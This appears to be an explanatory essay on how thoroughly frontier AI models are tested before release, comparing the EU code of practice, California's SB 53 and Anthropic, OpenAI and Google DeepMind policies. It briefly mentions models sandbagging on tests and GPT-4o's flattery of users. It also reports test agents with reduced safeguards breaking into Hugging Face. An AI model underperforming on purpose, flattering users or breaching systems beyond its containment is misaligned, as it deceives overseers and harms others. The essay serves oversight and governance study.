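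Outside evaluators have less reason to protect a launch, but the company decides what they see. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited METR's audit. Korbak and colleagues, who had worked with outside auditors that summer, still counted the collaboration among their proudest achievements. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. After the dismissals, the researchers feared that OpenAI would use them to justify narrowing or ending this work, and the company replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. California requires developers to report to a state agency every three months on the risks from models they use internally, but developers write these reports themselves and can include only what their staff have noticed.

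The three checks are less independent than they look. Suppose each would catch 60% of serious problems. If they were independent, only 6.4% of those problems would get past all three. But an evaluator who sees only logs the company selected, and speaks only to employees who are afraid to talk, could miss nearly everything the company missed. Evaluators could reduce this risk by choosing their own random sample of sessions and interviewing staff without managers present.

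## Rules on how thoroughly a model must be tested before release

Outside evaluators have mostly worked with the time and access a developer chose to give them. The developer has also decided how hard its own staff should try to find out what a model can do. The European Union's 2025 code of practice sets standards for both. It is more specific than the leading companies' own policies, but is voluntary and leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Neither the code nor those policies require the people who approve a launch to have used the model.

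### What the EU code asks of testers

General-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only the most advanced of them, which could pose "systemic risk", or harm on the scale of a whole society or market. Developers that sign the code must examine at least four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

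These developers run quick tests throughout a model's development and a full assessment before putting it on the market. In the full assessment, testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must test it with the kinds of tools and software that customers are likely to use. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

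How much testing the first standard requires depends on the threat. A lone amateur might try a few dozen prompts, which testers could match in a day. A well-funded criminal group might spend months building its own software around the model, and a skilled team would need much longer to match that.

Testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Samwald and colleagues list three signs of this: a doctorate or equivalent experience, having developed a respected test for the risk, or three years of work in a relevant field. None of these requires experience with the model itself, so a virologist who has hardly used a chatbot could qualify. However, the two elicitation standards should lead the developer to pair the virologist with a heavy user.

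The developer must give testers adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its chain of thought and internal activity. Testers also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can spot bugs or refusals that make a score too low. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to test for most risks with most methods.

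Outsiders must also test the model, with the same standard of access and time. They must be financially independent of the developer and free to reach their own conclusions. A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is if it searched early for qualified testers, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code came out.

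The second exemption relies partly on quick benchmarks. The new model must score no higher than the old one, apart from negligible differences. This is a weak check when the benchmarks are saturated. For example, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench hacking task it attempted, so even a much stronger successor could not score higher. The developer must also know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. This should stop an honest developer from using the exemption for such a successor, but it depends on the developer's own judgement.

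### Margins and monitoring

Under the code, a developer sorts each risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities and decides which tiers are acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin because the model may improve after the assessment, the testers may have missed some of its abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. When setting the margin, the developer should consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

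For example, suppose a company decides that a score of 70% on a hacking test would be unacceptable, and its new model scores 58%. To judge whether that 12-point margin is large enough, the company needs records from retesting its older models. Suppose those records show that initial tests usually underestimate a model's score by about five points, and that better tools add another eight in the six months after launch. The company should then expect the new model to reach about 71%, so the margin is too small.

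The code doesn't say how large the margin should be, perhaps because a margin is hard to establish through testing, as Anthropic found. An early version of its policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict this confidently. It had relied on rough predictions instead.

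After launch, the developer must keep looking for signs that it misjudged the risk. It can collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, or watch public forums. It must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. METR had weaker protection when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

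### What is binding

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. One way developers can show that they have done so is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with these duties.

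The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can also comply with the Act by other means, and the Commission could begin enforcing the rules only on 2 August 2026. A developer that gives testers ten days instead of 20 has therefore not automatically broken the law. Even a company that has signed the code could argue that ten days were enough for a particular risk. However, following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

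No EU official has to approve a model before launch. The developer sends a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report first. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's work from each relevant test, though five are too few to show how often a model fails.

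Under the code, a developer must do the full assessment before putting a model on the market, so a model that only the developer's staff use might never be fully assessed. Quick tests would still apply to it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside evaluation or set a minimum for elicitation or testing time. It affects testing mainly by making a company's own promises enforceable, since the state can seek a fine if the company breaks its published framework. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little. Anthropic, for instance, handles legal requirements in documents separate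 from its main safety policy.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed stricter federal rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require every frontier developer to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the company, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one.

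### Three company policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that a model is dangerous, but sets no standard for how thoroughly testers must elicit the model's capabilities. The company says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide on any resulting plans for launch or development.

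The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic must get an outside review if a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the published report leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusion. The trust can also request an outside review. Anthropic asks these reviewers for comments within 30 days. They assess the company's written argument, and the policy does not guarantee them access to the model.

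Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Many of them probably use the models heavily, so they may notice if the report doesn't match their experience. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the new reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself.

OpenAI published its current Preparedness Framework in April 2025. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* highlights a useful principle in the framework, which is to treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI plans to run frequent tests that need few resources, and less frequent, rigorous "Deep Dives". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and may recommend a launch, more tests or stronger protection. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness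 Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision.

It is less clear who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "early warning" tests, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level of ability. Testers try to give the model the kind of scaffolding that people are likely to build around it. If a model has reached a critical level, a company governance body must accept a written safety case before general release.

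| Policy | Who must test the model | How hard they must try | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Qualified staff and, unless exempt, independent outsiders | As hard as likely misusers, and with customers' likely tools | The company, with a board committee or similar body overseeing the process |
| Anthropic | Its own experts | "Significant effort" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
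| OpenAI | Its own testers | Repeated quick tests and occasional deep ones | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Its own testers | With suitable scaffolding | A company governance body |

The companies often exceed these minimums. Anthropic and OpenAI have used outside testers when their own policies did not clearly require it. But a company can drop a voluntary practice when a launch is urgent, which is when outside testing is most useful.

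The code requires developers to give those responsible for risk appropriate "access to information and knowledge", which gives some support for recording how much executives used a model before approving it. It also presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not run research or products.

### How much better elicitation changes a score

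Cases where testers fell short are some of the best evidence that testing rules need an elicitation standard. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. The company considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team gave a more precise account in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that it was unlikely to matter.

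Repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 65% figure is the right one if an attacker can tell which attempt worked, and the 10% figure is right otherwise. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually tell, but someone with ten different recipes for a dangerous chemical may not know which one is correct.

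In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 on low-level code, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the speedup. The comparison is clean because the model and the task stayed the same. But the test covered only one task, and a scaffold that helps a model write faster code may not help at all with biology.

According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found in 2024 that better elicitation could matter much more than the choice between model versions on some agent tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor's own sketch for SWE-bench Verified cannot confirm this, because the steps that removed a scaffold or tools also changed the model.

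A better experiment would give the same model to several equally skilled teams, allow each team three, ten or 20 days, and compare their best scores. If scores levelled off after ten days, a longer test would add little. If they were still rising at 20 days, the code's example would be too short for that kind of risk.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra shows that more testing can change a formal decision. On 7 August 2026, the company could determine only that the model might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further tests, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold.

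### Time with the model

Outside testers have sometimes had far less than 20 business days. The UK's AI Security Institute had three business days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to study the failures, improve the setup and try again.

Developers may not have to delay a launch to give testers more time. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks, or about 30 business days, before the company announced it. Outsiders who received the model within the first two weeks could have had their full 20 business days before the announcement. However, they would have been testing an unfinished version, and someone would have had to check whether later changes affected the results.

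Amodei (2026) proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called in September for each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

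In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of frontier development. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then.

Under this arrangement, evaluators present throughout internal deployment could use a model for weeks and watch how skilled staff set it up, which would give them the time and experience to become intensive users before launch. They could also examine models that the company never releases, which the EU code largely leaves to quick tests.

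Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day would need their independence protected, because they may come to share the staff's assumptions and may not want to lose their access by publishing a harsh finding. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would having someone other than the company assign and pay them. In the September plan, Amodei did not give the evaluators a say over launches, so executives could still overrule them.

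### Are long tests worth it?

A few dozen testers can miss rare behaviour that millions of users will encounter. A test of 10,000 sessions, for example, will usually miss something that happens once in 100,000. This is a weaker objection to tests of capability, because one properly checked success shows that a model can do something. A small team of experts with good tools may get that success sooner than a million people using the model for everyday tasks.

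Staged access, which the code lists as a possible safeguard, is the best way to deal with rare behaviour. The developer first opens the model to a small or vetted group, watches what happens and gradually lets in more people. It can also wait before making the model's weights available for download, since it cannot take them back.

Suppose a flaw would cause harm 200 times a day if everyone had the model. Staff notice it after 20 cases and need another three days to fix it. With a full release, the flaw causes harm 620 times, including 600 while staff work on the fix. If only a random 5% of users have the model, the flaw causes harm ten times a day. Staff take two days to notice it and three to fix it, so it causes harm 50 times in total. Releasing the model in stages greatly reduces the number of cases that occur while staff respond, although it takes just as many cases to reveal the flaw.

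The benefit of a limited first release depends on whether the first users resemble later ones and whether staff watch for the right problems. Project Glasswing's partners were security specialists, so staff could learn little from them about how a lonely teenager would use the same model. The small trial of GPT-4o in April 2025 included ordinary users, but OpenAI tracked their ratings and return visits when it needed to look for flattery by the model.

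A more serious objection is that extra testing delays release. Anthropic released new Fable models in June, September and November 2026. If each model leads the field for about three months, four more weeks of testing could use up nearly a third of that time. Safety work during development also takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

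Developers can reduce the delay by starting outside tests during internal use. The code also lets them reuse earlier results that still apply, and it exempts models that add no new risk. Running fewer tests well may be better than rushing. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late because its teams were refining their elicitation. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The longer interval was sensible for test quality, but six months is a long time when models improve this quickly, so the quick tests in between have to be good enough to show when a full evaluation is due.

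Thorough testing can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could fully test their hacking ability. A rule that requires testers to use the least restricted version of a model should therefore also require strong containment.

The last objection is that full elicitation tests a model under conditions no user will encounter. A tester may remove the safeguards, build special software and make hundreds of attempts, while a customer types one question into an app. The result would be a poor guide to what that customer can expect, and a company that relied on it alone might restrict a useful model without good reason.

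A determined attacker may remove safeguards and build special software, and ordinary products often catch up with a tester's setup within months. The code therefore requires tests that match both likely misusers and normal customers. The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. If only the second risk is high, the launch depends on how well the safeguards work, and the developer should spend the remaining testing time trying to break them.
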